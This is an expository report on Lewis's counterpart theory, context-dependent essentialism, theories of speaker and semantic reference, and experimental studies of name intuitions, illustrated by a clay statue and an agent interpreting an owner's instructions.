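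A thing can also have two counterparts in one world, such as twins who resemble it equally. Kripke's proof then fails in Lewis's theory as well. There, "x is necessarily identical with y" means that in any world, every counterpart of x is identical with every counterpart of y. This is false if x and y are one thing with twin counterparts. Kripke and the logician Allen Hazen objected that the theory interferes with the logic of identity. Lewis replied that it only appears to, because the box, the symbol for "necessarily", is an abbreviation. When we write out the hidden "every counterpart", the step Kripke needs is not a case of "whatever is true of x is true of y".

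We can treat the lump Lumpl and the statue Goliath as one object by using two counterpart relations, one based on resemblance between lumps and the other on resemblance between statues. The name "Lumpl" brings the first relation to mind, and "Goliath" the second. Lewis had used the same device to treat a person and their body as one object.

### Weighing the similarities

Whether two things are similar overall depends on how much each respect of similarity matters. Lewis listed four unsettled questions about the counterpart relation: which respects count, how much weight each has, how similar a thing must be, and how far a strong candidate excludes a weaker one. Context partly settles these questions, and does so differently on different occasions.

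A small calculation shows how this works, although the numbers are invented and Lewis gave none. Give a candidate 1 for material if it matches David's clay and 0 if it doesn't, and the same for shape. Then:

score = (weight of material × match in material) + (weight of shape × match in shape)

A candidate is a counterpart if it scores at least 0.5. Since nothing exists in two worlds, a candidate matches David's clay if it is very similar clay with a similar history. When a laboratory is about to date the clay, the weights might be 0.8 for material and 0.2 for shape. When the owner is planning an exhibition of figure sculpture, they might be 0.2 for material and 0.8 for shape.

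| Candidate in another world | Score in the laboratory | Score at the exhibition |
|---|---|---|
| Clay statue | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bronze statue | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Clay ball | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Bronze ball | 0 | 0 |

In the laboratory, David's counterparts are the clay statue and the clay ball. Both are clay, so David is essentially clay but could have been a ball. At the exhibition, the counterparts are the clay statue and the bronze statue, so David essentially has the shape of a boy with a sling but could have been bronze. David and the other worlds are the same in both columns. The columns match the rows for the material and shape criteria in Pelman's table, except that the people talking now supply the criterion.

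Which properties are essential depends on the required score as well as the weights. If a counterpart must score at least 0.9, only the clay statue qualifies in either column, and both material and shape are essential. If a score of zero is enough, all four qualify and neither property is essential. Lewis allowed for contexts as extreme as these, including one where everything is a counterpart of everything and nothing has an essence worth mentioning.

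Matches can also come in degrees, which helps with cases where a statue is repaired. Suppose a figure in another world has David's shape, but a fraction b of its material is bronze. With the laboratory's weights it scores 0.8 × (1 − b) + 0.2, which doesn't fall below 0.5 until b passes 0.625. So David could have been five-eighths bronze, and being at least three-eighths clay is essential to it. This is much more sensible than the view that a single patch of fresh clay gives the owner a different statue. But a real owner has no such numbers and probably wouldn't know how to answer if asked for them.

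Strictly, these scores concern how David could have been, but an agent with a pot of bronze needs to know what David can survive. In *Counterpart Theory and Quantified Modal Logic*, Lewis wrote that the sameness between you and your counterparts is no more literal identity than the sameness between you today and you tomorrow. If that is right, we can also weigh similarities over time and take into account that each year's figure developed from the previous year's. This history favours the repaired statue over a bought copy, however good the copy is.

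### Saying it helps to make it true

According to Lewis, hearers mostly work out a speaker's weights from what the speaker says, by accommodation. If someone says "David could not have been bronze", the hearers look for a way of comparing things on which all of David's counterparts are clay. If there is a reasonable one, they adopt it, and the statement is then true. If someone else answers, "Of course it could. It would still be the boy with the sling", the hearers can shift to comparing shapes. Lewis concluded that it is hard to say anything false about essences.

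Lewis applied this to Kripke's claims about origins. Having the same origin is just one respect of similarity. When followers of Kripke say that Elizabeth could not have had other parents, they give origin decisive weight, and what they say is then true. Lewis thought we sometimes need that weighting. We can imagine that Hitler led a blameless life while some other man did everything that Hitler actually did. The other man resembles the actual Hitler far more in overall character and career, so the blameless man is Hitler's counterpart only if sharing his origin outweighs those similarities.

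Accommodation has limits. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), Lewis imagines someone who claims that Hubert Humphrey, who lost the 1968 US presidential election, could have been a poached egg but could not have been a human being with different parents. A comparison loose enough to allow the egg will surely also allow the man with different parents, so hearers can find no sensible weights that make the whole claim true.

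A single sentence may also need two standards of similarity. The philosopher Fred Feldman pointed out that one person can truly say to another, "I could have been more like you than like the way I actually am." This would be very hard to make sense of if the same standard decided both how the speaker could have been and whom the speaker would then resemble more. Lewis answered that the sentence uses one standard to choose the speaker's counterparts, perhaps by origin, and another to describe how they turned out. That is plausible, but it means that even a hearer who knows the general context well may have to sort out several standards within a few words.

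Accommodation explains why the clay and bronze cases feel so different when somebody retells them with a new emphasis. It also creates a problem, as Lewis's opponents rightly notice. If Kripke and a critic disagree about whether a table could have come from another block of wood, each may be speaking truly by his own weights, and then it is not clear what they disagree about. Perhaps they disagree about which comparison to adopt, as people do when they argue about whether a tomato is a vegetable, though neither Kripke nor the critic would describe their argument that way.

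### Humphrey's complaint

Kripke's best-known objection also concerns Humphrey, who we say might have won the election. On Lewis's theory, this is true because a man who resembles Humphrey wins in some other world. Kripke argued that this is about somebody else, and that Humphrey could not care less whether another man, however much like him, won in another world.

Lewis replied that Humphrey himself might have won. Humphrey has this property because his own character and circumstances make some winners his counterparts. Those winners help explain what "might have won" means, but the statement is still about Humphrey.

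Lewis also considered an answer on which the same Humphrey, in a sense, both loses and wins. Humphrey would be a huge object spread over many worlds, with one part that loses here and another that wins elsewhere. Lewis thought this did not help. Belonging to the same larger whole as a winner does not make the victory Humphrey's own, because in this world he already belongs to a whole made up of himself and Nixon, who won. The counterpart relation between the winning and losing parts is what matters, and the original theory already included it.

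Lewis's reply seems good enough as an account of what the sentence means, but it explains less well why its truth should trouble Humphrey. This complaint is about the other worlds and their inhabitants, which we can give up while still holding that context decides what is essential. Lewis suggested that anyone who insists on the very same Humphrey should think of worlds as stories about him, one true and the rest false. We would still have to decide whether a story about a bronze figure with a sling is a story about David, and people in the laboratory could still decide differently from people at the exhibition.

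A similar worry arises for the owner, who wants David itself kept safe, not something like it. But Lewis postulated in 1968 that nothing is a counterpart of anything else in its own world, so a replica in a dealer's catalogue is not a counterpart of David, even if it has exactly the same shape. He later gave up the postulate for very undemanding comparisons but kept it for ordinary ones. The theory therefore gives an agent no grounds to sell the original and buy a cast.

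### Do people change what is possible by talking?

If "David could have been bronze" is true when said at the exhibition but false when said in the laboratory, the curators can seem to have made something possible for a piece of clay merely by changing the subject. The objection is that Lewis has confused contingency with dependence on context.

A truth is contingent if the world could have made it false, whereas a sentence depends on context if people use it to say different things on different occasions. Nencha compares claims about essence with claims that one thing is close to another. A traveller may call a station close when driving and far away when walking, even though the station has not moved.

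Lewis respects the difference. Suppose the people in the laboratory say, "If we had been planning an exhibition, David could have been bronze." By the weights they are using, this is false, because their plans don't affect which things match David's clay. They can truly say only that, if they had been planning an exhibition, they could have used the words "David could have been bronze" to say something true. Divers makes the general point that we may use language to pick out which similarities are at issue without those similarities depending on language.

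This answers the charge, but it will not satisfy someone who believes there is a single fact about whether David could have been bronze. Lewis offers two objective facts instead, one about David's counterparts in material and the other about its counterparts in shape.

### When no weighting helps

Kit Fine used Socrates and the set containing him to distinguish what is necessary to a thing from what belongs to its nature. This distinction is harder for Lewis to accommodate. Fine denies, for instance, that it is part of Socrates's nature that there are sets. This denial seems reasonable, and on Lewis's view a reasonable claim about essences should create a context in which it is true. But if there are sets in every possible world, then every counterpart of Socrates lives in a world with sets, whichever similarity we use to choose the counterparts, so Fine's denial is false in every context.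 Since Lewis's theory can let Kafka's readers say that Gregor Samsa could have been an insect, its failure to allow Fine's denial is a problem for his theory.

A follower of Lewis can add a second condition, so that a property is essential to a thing in a context if all its counterparts have it and it was also one of the properties used to choose them. When we choose Socrates' counterparts because they are human, being human meets both conditions. His counterparts also live in worlds with sets, but we didn't choose them for that, so living in a world with sets is necessary to Socrates but not essential. Likewise, at the exhibition, David's shape is essential to it, but being distinct from the Eiffel Tower is not.

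This gives Fine the verdicts he wanted only in suitable contexts, but he wanted them in every context. He had also already objected that we can't judge which properties are relevant to a thing unless we have some idea of its essence. A follower of Lewis can reply that relevance comes from the speakers' interests, but Fine denies this. The extra condition is still an improvement for practical purposes, because it leaves an agent with a short list of properties that somebody cares about.

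### How much essentialism is left

In 1968 Lewis called essentialism congenial. By 1983 he was saying that he offered no wholehearted defence of it, and that a true essentialist might well think him "a false friend". Nencha shows that both remarks can be fair, because Quine's phrase "Aristotelian essentialism" covers three separate claims:

- The semantic claim is that a sentence such as "David is essentially clay" has the same truth-value in every context. Lewis rejects this, since the sentence is true in the laboratory and false at the exhibition.
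- The metasemantic claim concerns how a sentence comes to mean what it does in a context. It is that the way we describe or think of David plays no part in selecting the similarity that counts. Lewis rejects this as well, because calling David a statue can be enough to bring its shape to the fore.
- The metaphysical claim is that the facts that make the sentence true do not depend on how we describe or think of David. Lewis accepts this. Once the context has selected a similarity, it is a plain fact which things have it and what else they have in common.

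Because of these facts, people can still make discoveries about essences. If we choose David's counterparts for their shape, it is no surprise that the shape is essential. But we may also discover that nothing can hold the shape of a boy with a sling unless it is solid. Being solid would then be essential to David too, although nobody had it in mind. The owner can be wrong about this, just as with the plaster.

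Nencha concludes that Aristotelian essentialism survives in Lewis's metaphysics, which seems too generous. By the same standard, we could be Aristotelians about closeness, because once we have settled how far counts as close, whether the station is close is an objective matter. Yet nobody thinks that being close is part of the station's nature. Kripke and Putnam wanted the nature of the thing to favour one comparison over the others, as the composition of water seems to when we ask what else could be water. Lewis can say that a chemist has good reasons to compare liquids by their composition, but those reasons belong to the chemist and don't come from the nature of the liquids.

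On Lewis's account, an agent could know everything about David and every possible statue and lump of clay, and still not know whether the clay ball would be David, because that also depends on how much material and shape matter in the conversation in which the owner gave the instruction. An owner who is thinking of the exhibition and an agent that has just dealt with the laboratory may weigh material and shape differently without either noticing.

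## Whose context counts, the speaker's or the audience's

If context decides what would count as David, we still need to know whose context it is. Lewis explained how hearers can adopt a speaker's way of comparing things, but they can do this only if they notice it. An owner thinking of the exhibition and an agent thinking of the laboratory may never find out that they have different contexts in mind.

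Philosophers have mostly discussed this question by looking at words such as "that" and "she", which plainly depend on context. Some think the speaker's intention decides what such a word picks out. Others think what a competent audience could recognise as the speaker's intention decides it, and still others think the conventions of the language do.

### What the speaker intends

Paul Grice laid the foundation for the appeal to intention in 1957. On his account, a speaker means something by an utterance if they intend it to affect the audience, such as by producing a belief, and intend the audience's recognition of this intention to help produce the effect. What the speaker means in this sense differs from what the words mean. In an example from the lecture notes *Kripke on Donnellan*, someone says that the cops are around the corner. The words mean that the police are nearby, but the speaker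 may well have meant "let's split".

The best argument for going by the speaker's intention is that people give instructions to get what they want, and use words to tell the hearer what that is. If the owner meant the figure of the boy, an agent that saves only the clay has not done what the owner asked, even if its mistake was a natural one.

David Kaplan eventually reached a similar view about "that". He first held that a demonstration, typically a pointing gesture, determines what the word picks out. Jeffrey King's *The Metasemantics of Contextual Sensitivity* sets out the difficulties, several of which Kaplan had noticed. Someone can shout "Stop that man" without any gesture when only one man is rushing to the door. Someone else may wave towards a child, a bike and a surfboard and say, "That is for big waves," meaning the surfboard. Even someone who points precisely at a man also points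 at his shirt and buttons, just as someone who points at the statue on the plinth also points at the clay. Kaplan later held that the speaker's "directing intention" to talk about a thing determines what "that" picks out, at least when the speaker can perceive the thing.

In King's counterexample, he is on a pier with thousands of people in sight. He fixes his attention on one distant swimmer, waves vaguely to the north and says, "She looks like a strong swimmer." Nobody else could know whom he means. It seems wrong that "she" refers to this woman merely because he was thinking of her. An agent could make the same complaint about an owner who had the exhibition in mind but gave no hint of it.

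### The man with the martini

Donnellan's *Reference and definite descriptions* (1966) describes a case in which the speaker's intention seems to override the words. A guest at a party sees a man holding a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The glass contains water, but the guest has still asked about that man, and anyone who knows him can answer. Donnellan called this the referential use of a description.

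Donnellan contrasted it with the same question asked by the chairman of a teetotallers' union, who has heard that somebody at the union's party is drinking a martini. The chairman means whoever is drinking it. If the report is false, he has not asked about anyone. Donnellan called this use attributive, and thought the difference did not seem to come from any ambiguity in the words.

Kripke replied to Donnellan in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977). The conventions of the language and the facts together determine an expression's semantic referent. The speaker's referent is what the speaker wants to talk about. In Kripke's version of the party, someone says, "The man over there drinking champagne is happy tonight." The speaker has in mind a cheerful teetotaller with a glass of water. The semantic referent is another man over there, who really is drinking champagne and is miserable.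 What the speaker said is therefore strictly false, although it conveyed something true about the teetotaller.

Kripke pointed out that the same thing happens with names. Two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other answers, "Raking the leaves." In a sense they are talking about Smith, but nobody concludes that "Jones" has a second meaning on which it names Smith. Kripke also imagined a community that stipulates that "the so-and-so" always means the only so-and-so. At a party, its members would still sometimes misdescribe the man with the water and manage to talk about him anyway. Conversations like Donnellan's therefore can't show that descriptions in English work differently. Kripke called his conclusions methodological and did not claim to have proved that English descriptions work the same way.

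The audience has little part in Kripke's distinction between speaker's reference and semantic reference. In *Speaker's Reference, Semantic Reference and Public Reference*, Smit adds the public referent, which is whatever best fits the publicly available evidence about what the speaker wants to talk about. Suppose someone mentions "the richest man in the world" when Carlos Slim is somewhat richer than Bill Gates. The public evidence suggests that the speaker means Gates, but the speaker believes that Warren Buffett is the richest and wants to talk about him. Slim is then the semantic referent, Gates the public referent and Buffett the speaker's referent.

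Smit argues that our reactions to Donnellan's cases depend at least partly on the public referent. He imagines that Bob makes the remark about the champagne drinker while hallucinating. Bob wants to talk about Donald, who is happy but somewhere else, and everyone naturally takes Bob to mean a happy teetotaller across the room. Nobody is tempted to say that Bob said something true about Donald. In the original cases the speaker's referent was also the public referent, so those cases could not show which one mattered.

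When a speaker asks an assistant for the file on the richest man in the world, the assistant has only public evidence to go on. The assistant could reasonably bring the file on Gates when the speaker wanted Buffett's. Whether a hearer deserves blame is a separate question from whether the hearer did what the speaker wanted, and a single notion of "what the instruction referred to" tends to conflate the two.

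### What a competent audience could recognise

Speakers can rely on what Robert Stalnaker called the common ground, which is what speaker and audience both take for granted, and take each other to take for granted. If the owner and the agent have each read about the exhibition in separate letters, and neither knows that the other has, the exhibition isn't yet common ground between them. Stalnaker represented the common ground by the set C of possible worlds in which everything in it is true. To assert something is to propose making this set smaller. If the audience accepts the assertion, and P is the set of worlds where it is true, the new set is C ∩ P, the worlds in both.

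King uses the common ground to combine the speaker's intention with what an audience could recognise. On his "coordination account", an object is what a use of "that" or "she" picks out if it meets two conditions:

- The speaker intends it to be what the word picks out.
- A competent, attentive and reasonable hearer who knew the common ground would know that the speaker intends this.

The second condition concerns an ideal hearer, so a speaker can succeed even if the actual audience is not listening. The remark on the pier fails because even an ideal hearer could not identify the swimmer. The account also explains how people can point at one thing and talk about another. In King's example, everyone in a seminar knows that Glenn always sits in a certain chair, now empty, and that he is away skiing. The speaker points at the chair and says, "I bet he is having fun right now." Pointing at the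 chair is enough to show that the speaker means Glenn.

Stojnic, Stone and Lepore (2013), in *Deixis (Even Without Pointing)*, describe a more awkward case. A speaker believes that Ann is standing behind him, but Sue has taken her place. His audience came in after the switch and doesn't know about it. He points over his shoulder and says, "She is smart." He doesn't intend to talk about Sue, and no one in the audience could know that he means Ann, so by King's two conditions "she" refers to nobody. Yet the audience easily understands him to be calling Sue smart. In King's later version, the intention that most immediately controls the use of the word determines its referent, so "she" refers to Sue. Stojnic and colleagues agree that this version does much better.

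Even with this repair, it's unclear whether King's account can cover the criterion of identity for a statue. King wants to extend the account to words such as "tall" and "ready", which leaves open what someone is ready for. Michael Glanzberg objected that, on a leading theory of "tall", context supplies a mathematical function from adjective meanings to degrees, and ordinary speakers have no intentions about such a function. King accepted this, but answered that speakers can intend something simpler. A person who calls someone "smart" may have in mind a kind of person who is only just smart enough, and this determines the required degree. Similarly, the owner has probably never thought about a criterion of identity, but may well think of David as the figure that people come to see. If so, the owner has an intention that favours shape.

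The owner's intention may also be less definite than this. Someone who says "All the beer is in the fridge" means only some of the world's beer, but probably doesn't specifically mean the beer they just bought or the beer they just carried in from the car. King suggests that the speaker intends a range of such properties, and that their answer to "Did you mean the beer that we just bought?" would show this. Roberts (2024), in *Anaphora resolution vs. supplementation*, disputes most of King's examples of this kind. On her view, the words take their meaning from something already under discussion, much as a pronoun does, so they are not underspecified.

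The looseness does no harm with the beer, because every property in the range picks out the same bottles. "The clay figure" and "the figure that people come to see" also pick out the same object today. But if an agent replaces the clay with bronze, only the second description will still fit, and the owner may never have chosen between the two.

King's condition on the hearer also assumes that there is one common ground for the hearer to know. Stalnaker called a context defective when the people in it take different things for granted, and the owner, who has the exhibition in mind, and the agent from the laboratory are in such a context. We can't use King's account to decide which of them is right. At most, we can conclude from it that the owner hasn't done enough to make the intention recognisable, which is a reasonable criticism of the owner but leaves the agent without a reading to act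 on.

### What the language settles

Stojnic and colleagues think linguistic rules determine what "she" and "that" refer to, even when nobody points. On their view, the context includes a ranking of things by prominence, and sentences and gestures change this ranking according to rules. "She" automatically refers to the highest-ranked thing that fits the word's grammar.

The ranking depends partly on how one part of a conversation relates to another. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Stanley if the second half describes an event parallel to the first, and Phil if it describes a result of the tickling. A sentence can relate to a visible scene in the same way. When a television cook says "That's an omelet" over a close-up of a pan, the sentence summarises what is on the screen, which makes the egg the most prominent thing.

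The strongest support for this view is the case of a speaker whose hand gets stuck. She means to point at Ann, but her muscles go numb and she points at Sue as she says, "She is happy." She in no way intended to pick out Sue. Yet a listener can reply, "That is false. Sue is not happy at all," and the most she can say in her defence is that she said it but didn't mean it. Conventions let us hold people to their words. This matters when someone who wasn't present has to rely on an instruction and can't ask what the speaker meant.

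One of King's other examples is harder for this view to explain. A man has just lost his father, who used to go to football games with him. He is watching television with a friend when an advertisement for tickets comes on, and the friend sees his pained look and says, "I know you miss him." "Him" clearly refers to the father, although nobody has mentioned him or pointed at anything. A defender of conventions can say that some relation between the remark and the man's expression makes the father prominent. But a listener seems unable to find this relation without considering what the friend is trying to say. Stojnic and colleagues accept that listeners must first work out how the parts of a conversation are related, and that step seems to require reasoning about intentions.

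Conventions are also least helpful where the owner and the agent disagree. The rules of English and people's past use of the name may determine that "David" refers to the object on the plinth. It is much less clear that they determine how much bronze it may contain. If Gibbard was right that the sort "statue" has its own criterion of identity, the convention for that noun would count against the sealed ball of clay, but it would hardly settle how many repairs are too many.

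### When speaker and hearer both construct the context

So far, this report has treated context as already in place when the speaker begins to talk. In *Context as a Spurious Concept* (1997), the computational linguist Graeme Hirst argued that in ordinary language the speaker and the interpreter construct it. He was criticising artificial intelligence research that treated contexts as ready-made objects in which statements are true or false, with fixed rules for moving from one context to another. He accepted that this approach works for databases built on different assumptions about the price of aircraft parts, but thought it could not explain conversation.

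Hirst compared "context" with "stressor", the word for anything that causes stress. A traffic jam is a stressor only for a driver who finds it stressful, so nobody could identify it as one by studying the traffic. Likewise, almost any fact about the world or the people talking can become part of the context by affecting what someone says or how someone interprets it. A speaker can largely choose which of these facts to use in forming an utterance, and the interpreter has similar discretion, whatever the speaker had in mind.

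For example, Ross Perot, in his first presidential campaign, warned of a "giant sucking sound" as American jobs went to Mexico under a trade agreement. Three years later, Jesse Jackson wrote that the giant sucking sound was that of young people being drawn into prison. His article had not mentioned Perot before that point, but the phrase made Perot's warning part of the context for readers who recognised it. This resembles accommodation, but Hirst also stressed the interpreter's freedom. He quoted the sociologist Donald Levine on Amharic, in which a speaker may say "Give me!" without specifying what. If the speaker then names something, the listener may well suspect that the speaker really wants something else.

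This discretion has limits. An interpreter has to take the words as given, and the grammar of pronouns makes the preceding text part of the context. The interpreter also has to consider some facts about the situation. Hirst cited research by Deborah Tannen showing that the intended force of certain American English sentences depends on the speaker's gender. In a cooperative conversation, the two sides "harmonize" their contexts by negotiating what is relevant, but Hirst thought they had no special obligation to do so.

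That last claim is plausible for poetry, advertising and political speech, from which Hirst took many of his examples. It is less plausible for someone who has agreed to carry out an instruction. An agent that looks after David on the owner's behalf is obliged to find out what the owner wants, though it must still decide which facts to attend to. Hirst described how people arrive at interpretations. Both sides have discretion, but that doesn't show they use it equally well.

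### Names that depend on context

Names can raise these problems too, even though a name is supposed to stay with its bearer. For example, a gallery may own two statues called David. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats names with more than one bearer as a problem both for theories that explain names by descriptions and for their rivals.

Munoz, in *His name is Socrates because that's what he's called*, suggests that a name works like a variable in algebra. Each use of the name carries a number, i, and the context supplies a function, g, which assigns individuals to numbers. Then:

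referent of "David" with number i = g(i), if i is one of the numbers that the name allows

Once the context has supplied g, the name refers to the same individual in every possible world, so a name can be both rigid and dependent on context. Munoz distinguishes shared names, such as "John", from unique ones, such as "California". A person can fully understand "John" without knowing anyone called John, but has to know which state California is to know what "California" means. On this account, context selects one of the gallery's two statues. The account doesn't specify what would make a bronze figure in another world the same individual, so it leaves the criterion of identity unchanged.

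Savage argues in *Descriptive Names and Shifty Characters* that the meaning of a name depends partly on how people introduced it. "Jack the Ripper" was presumably introduced for whoever committed certain murders. Suppose the police jail the wrong man, and everyone calls him Jack the Ripper for years. Once people discover the mistake, they will stop using the name for him and use it for the real murderer. They would not transfer the name "Gödel" in this way if they learned that somebody else had proved the incompleteness theorem. Yet if a prison guard had said before then that Jack was very polite, we wouldn't call the remark false just because the real murderer was rude.

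Savage concludes that the original description remains part of the name's meaning and can change what the name refers to over time, although the name is rigid at any one time. A name introduced by pointing keeps its referent permanently.

The difference matters if the owner introduced "David" as a name for the statue that won the prize, but the records listed the wrong winner. On Kripke's view, the name referred to the real winner all along, while on Savage's it referred to the statue in the records until somebody discovered the mistake. An agent that guarded the statue in the records until then was keeping David safe on Savage's view but neglecting it on Kripke's.

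Kripke's own distinction between speaker's referent and semantic referent explains the guard's remark more simply. The guard was talking about the prisoner, so the prisoner was the speaker's referent, but the name's semantic referent was the murderer throughout. We are reluctant to call the remark false for the same reason we are reluctant to correct the guest who asked about the man with the martini. Savage has a good argument against a different reply, that there are two names that merely sound alike. That reply doesn't explain why people drop the old name just as they adopt the new one. But she needs a further argument to show that the referent of a single name has changed.

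### Two hearers of one instruction

Two reasonable hearers can draw different conclusions from the same words. Suppose David's cracks have become much worse, and a curator leaves the message "save the original". The staff can treat the clay so that it lasts, but then the figure will slump out of shape, or they can keep the figure's shape by replacing the crumbling clay with bronze. Treating the clay is the right way to follow the message if the clay matters, and replacing it is right if the shape matters.

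One hearer knows that a laboratory is interested in the clay. Before reading the message, she gives a probability of 0.3 to "the clay matters" and 0.7 to "the shape matters". She thinks the curator would use the word "original" with probability 0.6 if the clay mattered, but only 0.1 if the shape did. Bayes' rule tells her how to revise her first estimate:

probability of clay = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

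Another hearer has spent the year preparing the exhibition, and starts with only 0.05 for clay. He agrees with her about how likely the curator is to use the word on each reading:

probability of clay = (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.03 / 0.125 = 0.24

These numbers are all invented, but the two hearers can differ without either misunderstanding English. Both take full account of the fact that the word "original" is six times as likely on the clay reading as on the shape reading. If each acts on the more probable reading, she will treat the clay and he will order the bronze. Anyone who starts out giving the clay reading a probability above one in seven will end up favouring it.

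The hearers could also start with the same probabilities but differ about why someone would say "original". If the gallery has just been offered a cast of David, a curator who cares about the shape may use the word to rule out the cast. Suppose the offer raises the probability that such a curator says "original" from 0.1 to 0.5. A hearer who starts with a probability of 0.3 for the clay reading now ends at 0.18 / 0.53, or about 0.34, and orders the bronze as well.

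If the curator's intention decides what the message means, one of the original two hearers has understood it correctly, but neither can tell which from the message alone. On King's account, the curator may have failed to settle the matter, because an ideal hearer must know what the speaker intends, and a probability of 0.72 is well short of knowledge. The curator could have chosen clearer words, but how clear they need to be depends on who reads them. To bring the hearer from the exhibition up to 0.72, the curator would need a message about 49 times as likely on the clay reading as on the shape reading. The curator would see the need for such a message only after learning that this hearer had started at 0.05.

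## What experiments with ordinary speakers show

Kripke, Putnam and Lewis relied mostly on their own judgements about imagined cases. Since the 1990s, psychologists and philosophers have put similar cases to many other people. If Lewis is right that context decides what is essential, people who know the same facts about a thing should classify it differently when the purpose of the conversation changes. If the thing's own nature decides, changing the purpose should make no difference, except that people may sometimes speak more loosely.

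In the experiments on names, participants mostly judge whom a speaker is talking about in the actual situation, so these experiments test how a name gets its referent, not what the referent could have been. Experiments on nouns such as "water" come closer to testing the criterion of identity, because they examine what something needs to count as the same stuff.

### Gödel in New Jersey and Hong Kong

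In *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004) gave students Kripke's story in which Gödel takes credit for a theorem that Schmidt proved. Earlier psychological research suggested that East Asians rely more on similarity when classifying things, and Westerners more on causes. Kripke's theory relies on a causal chain of speakers, so Machery and colleagues predicted that Western students would side with him more often.

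The participants were 31 Western students at Rutgers University in New Jersey and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong, all fluent in English. They read about John, whose only belief about Gödel is that he proved the theorem. They were then asked whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the person who made the discovery or the person who got hold of the manuscript and claimed credit. A second story had the same structure but used a Chinese name, Tsu Ch'ung Chih. Students scored a point each time they chose the person who claimed credit, as Kripke would. The Western students averaged 1.13 points out of 2 and the Chinese students 0.63, so about 57% and 32% of their answers agreed with Kripke.

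Two further stories were based on Kripke's example of Jonah, who may have been a real man even if nobody did what the Bible says he did. On these stories the two groups of students averaged 1.23 and 1.32, which was not a significant difference. Machery and colleagues suggested that the stories may have been too long, or that students in both places were reluctant to interpret a speaker as talking about nobody.

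The disagreement within each group matters at least as much as the difference between the groups. Around four in ten of the Western answers favoured Schmidt, though Kripke thought it clear that we are not talking about Schmidt. An owner and an agent from the same town could agree on every fact about a prize and a faulty record and still differ about which statue "the winner's name" stands for.

Stanley (2008), in *What Kripke Should have Said*, replied that the Gödel story is only one of Kripke's many arguments against the description theory, so little follows if it fails. The modal argument about Aristotle doesn't depend on the Gödel story, but it doesn't work against descriptions tied to the actual world. Against those, Kripke needs cases where speakers are ignorant or mistaken, and the Gödel story is the best known of these. Mallon, Machery and colleagues, in *Against Arguments from Reference*,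 argued much more broadly that philosophers should stop deriving other philosophical claims from theories of reference, because the intuitions behind those theories vary across cultures and individuals.

### What the Gödel question measures

The question about John has two readings. A student who answers "Schmidt" may think that the name "Gödel" refers to Schmidt, or that John wants to talk about whoever proved the theorem, whatever the name refers to. This is Kripke's distinction between semantic reference and speaker's reference, and Machery and colleagues acknowledged that the two groups might have interpreted the question differently. Researchers have since reworded the question to remove the ambiguity, and the cultural difference has remained, although some critics think the new wording is still ambiguous.

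In a 2018 study, Devitt and Porot tested what people use a name to refer to without asking them about reference. They told participants that Tsu Ch'ung Chih had stolen an astronomical discovery, and then asked whether "Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a thief and a liar" is true. Anyone who answers "true" is using the name for the thief. Among Western adults, 81% answered "true", as Kripke would, and 95% gave his answer to a different sentence, which was "false". Toorman and Haukioja report these figures in *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, and say that the other follow-up studies mostly seem to replicate the original variation. In one of those studies, Li, Liu and colleagues claim to find the cultural difference already in children.

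Toorman and Haukioja suspect that participants who choose the thief may only be repeating the story's statement that Gödel stole the proof. To check this, they replaced the name with a word for a tool, which presumably applies to anything with the right function, regardless of the word's history. In one story, students learn that a "magnometer" measures magnetic fields, but the instruments in fact measure the spectrum of light. Participants then judged whether a magnometer can measure the spectrum of light. In a first experiment with 105 British participants, 57% of answers to the tool version of the Gödel question were "Kripke's", against 58% in the American data for the name. They concluded that most or all of the answers in such studies may not be evidence about names.

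The results of their second experiment were less bleak. They recruited 1,193 British participants, gave each one story, and excluded 150 who failed an attention check. The table shows the percentage of answers that agreed with Kripke or, where the word was not a name, would have agreed with him if it had been one.

| Story | Question | Name | Tool word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel type, Machery and colleagues | Whom or what is the speaker talking about? | 74% | 49% |
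| Gödel type, Li and colleagues | Whom or what is the speaker talking about? | 75% | 61% |
| Gödel type, Devitt and Porot | Sentence that Kripke would call false | 95% | 67% |
| Gödel type, Devitt and Porot | Sentence that Kripke would call true | 84% | 69% |
| Jonah type, Devitt and Porot | Sentence that Kripke would call false | 71% | 82% |
| Jonah type, Devitt and Porot | Sentence that Kripke would call true | 86% | 96% |

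In all four rows of the Gödel type, people gave Kripke's answer more often for names than for tool words, by 14 to 28 percentage points. Only the differences in the first and third rows are statistically significant. If the tool figures show how often people repeat the story, only the excess over them supports Kripke. It gives him some support, but much less than one would infer from the 95% alone. In the Jonah stories there is no excess. The 49% is also about what one would expect if people had chosen at random between the two available answers.

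Van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues combined the replications in a 2021 meta-analysis. Pooling gives a more precise estimate of how people answer the question, but it can't correct any fault that all the stories share. *Testing name swapping* (2025) tries to address the same concern with a new design that isn't modelled on the Gödel or Jonah stories.

None of this tests Lewis's view directly, because the researchers compared different people, or different words, without changing the purpose of the conversation.

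### Calling something by its old name

Experiments on identity through change also use names. Participants read about a person or object that changes drastically, and researchers check whether the participants keep using the old name. If they do, the researchers infer that the participants think it is still the same person or object.

Dranseika, Dagys and Berniūnas (2020), in *Proper Names, Rigidity, and Empirical Studies on Judgments of Identity Across Transformations*, argue that this inference is unreliable because it works only if the participant believes that the name in the story is rigid. A family may call each of its dogs "Rex", one after another, without believing that they are all the same dog. Someone may also stop calling a man by his old name when he becomes a monk, without doubting that he is the same man.

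Some researchers have justified the method by citing Kripke's theory, on which names are rigid. But participants may not share that theory, or may not apply it to the story they are given. The theory also doesn't settle what identity consists in, or how people think about identity and keep track of things. According to Dranseika and colleagues, philosophers have mostly asked the first question, whereas psychologists want to answer the second.

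If visitors to a gallery call a repaired bronze figure "David", they may think that David has survived, or they may only be reading the label on the plinth. Asking whether it is "the same statue" helps a little, but two casts from one mould can also be "the same statue", in the way that two people can own the same book. It would be better to ask something that depends on identity, such as whether the figure is the one the owner's grandmother bought.

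### What people call water

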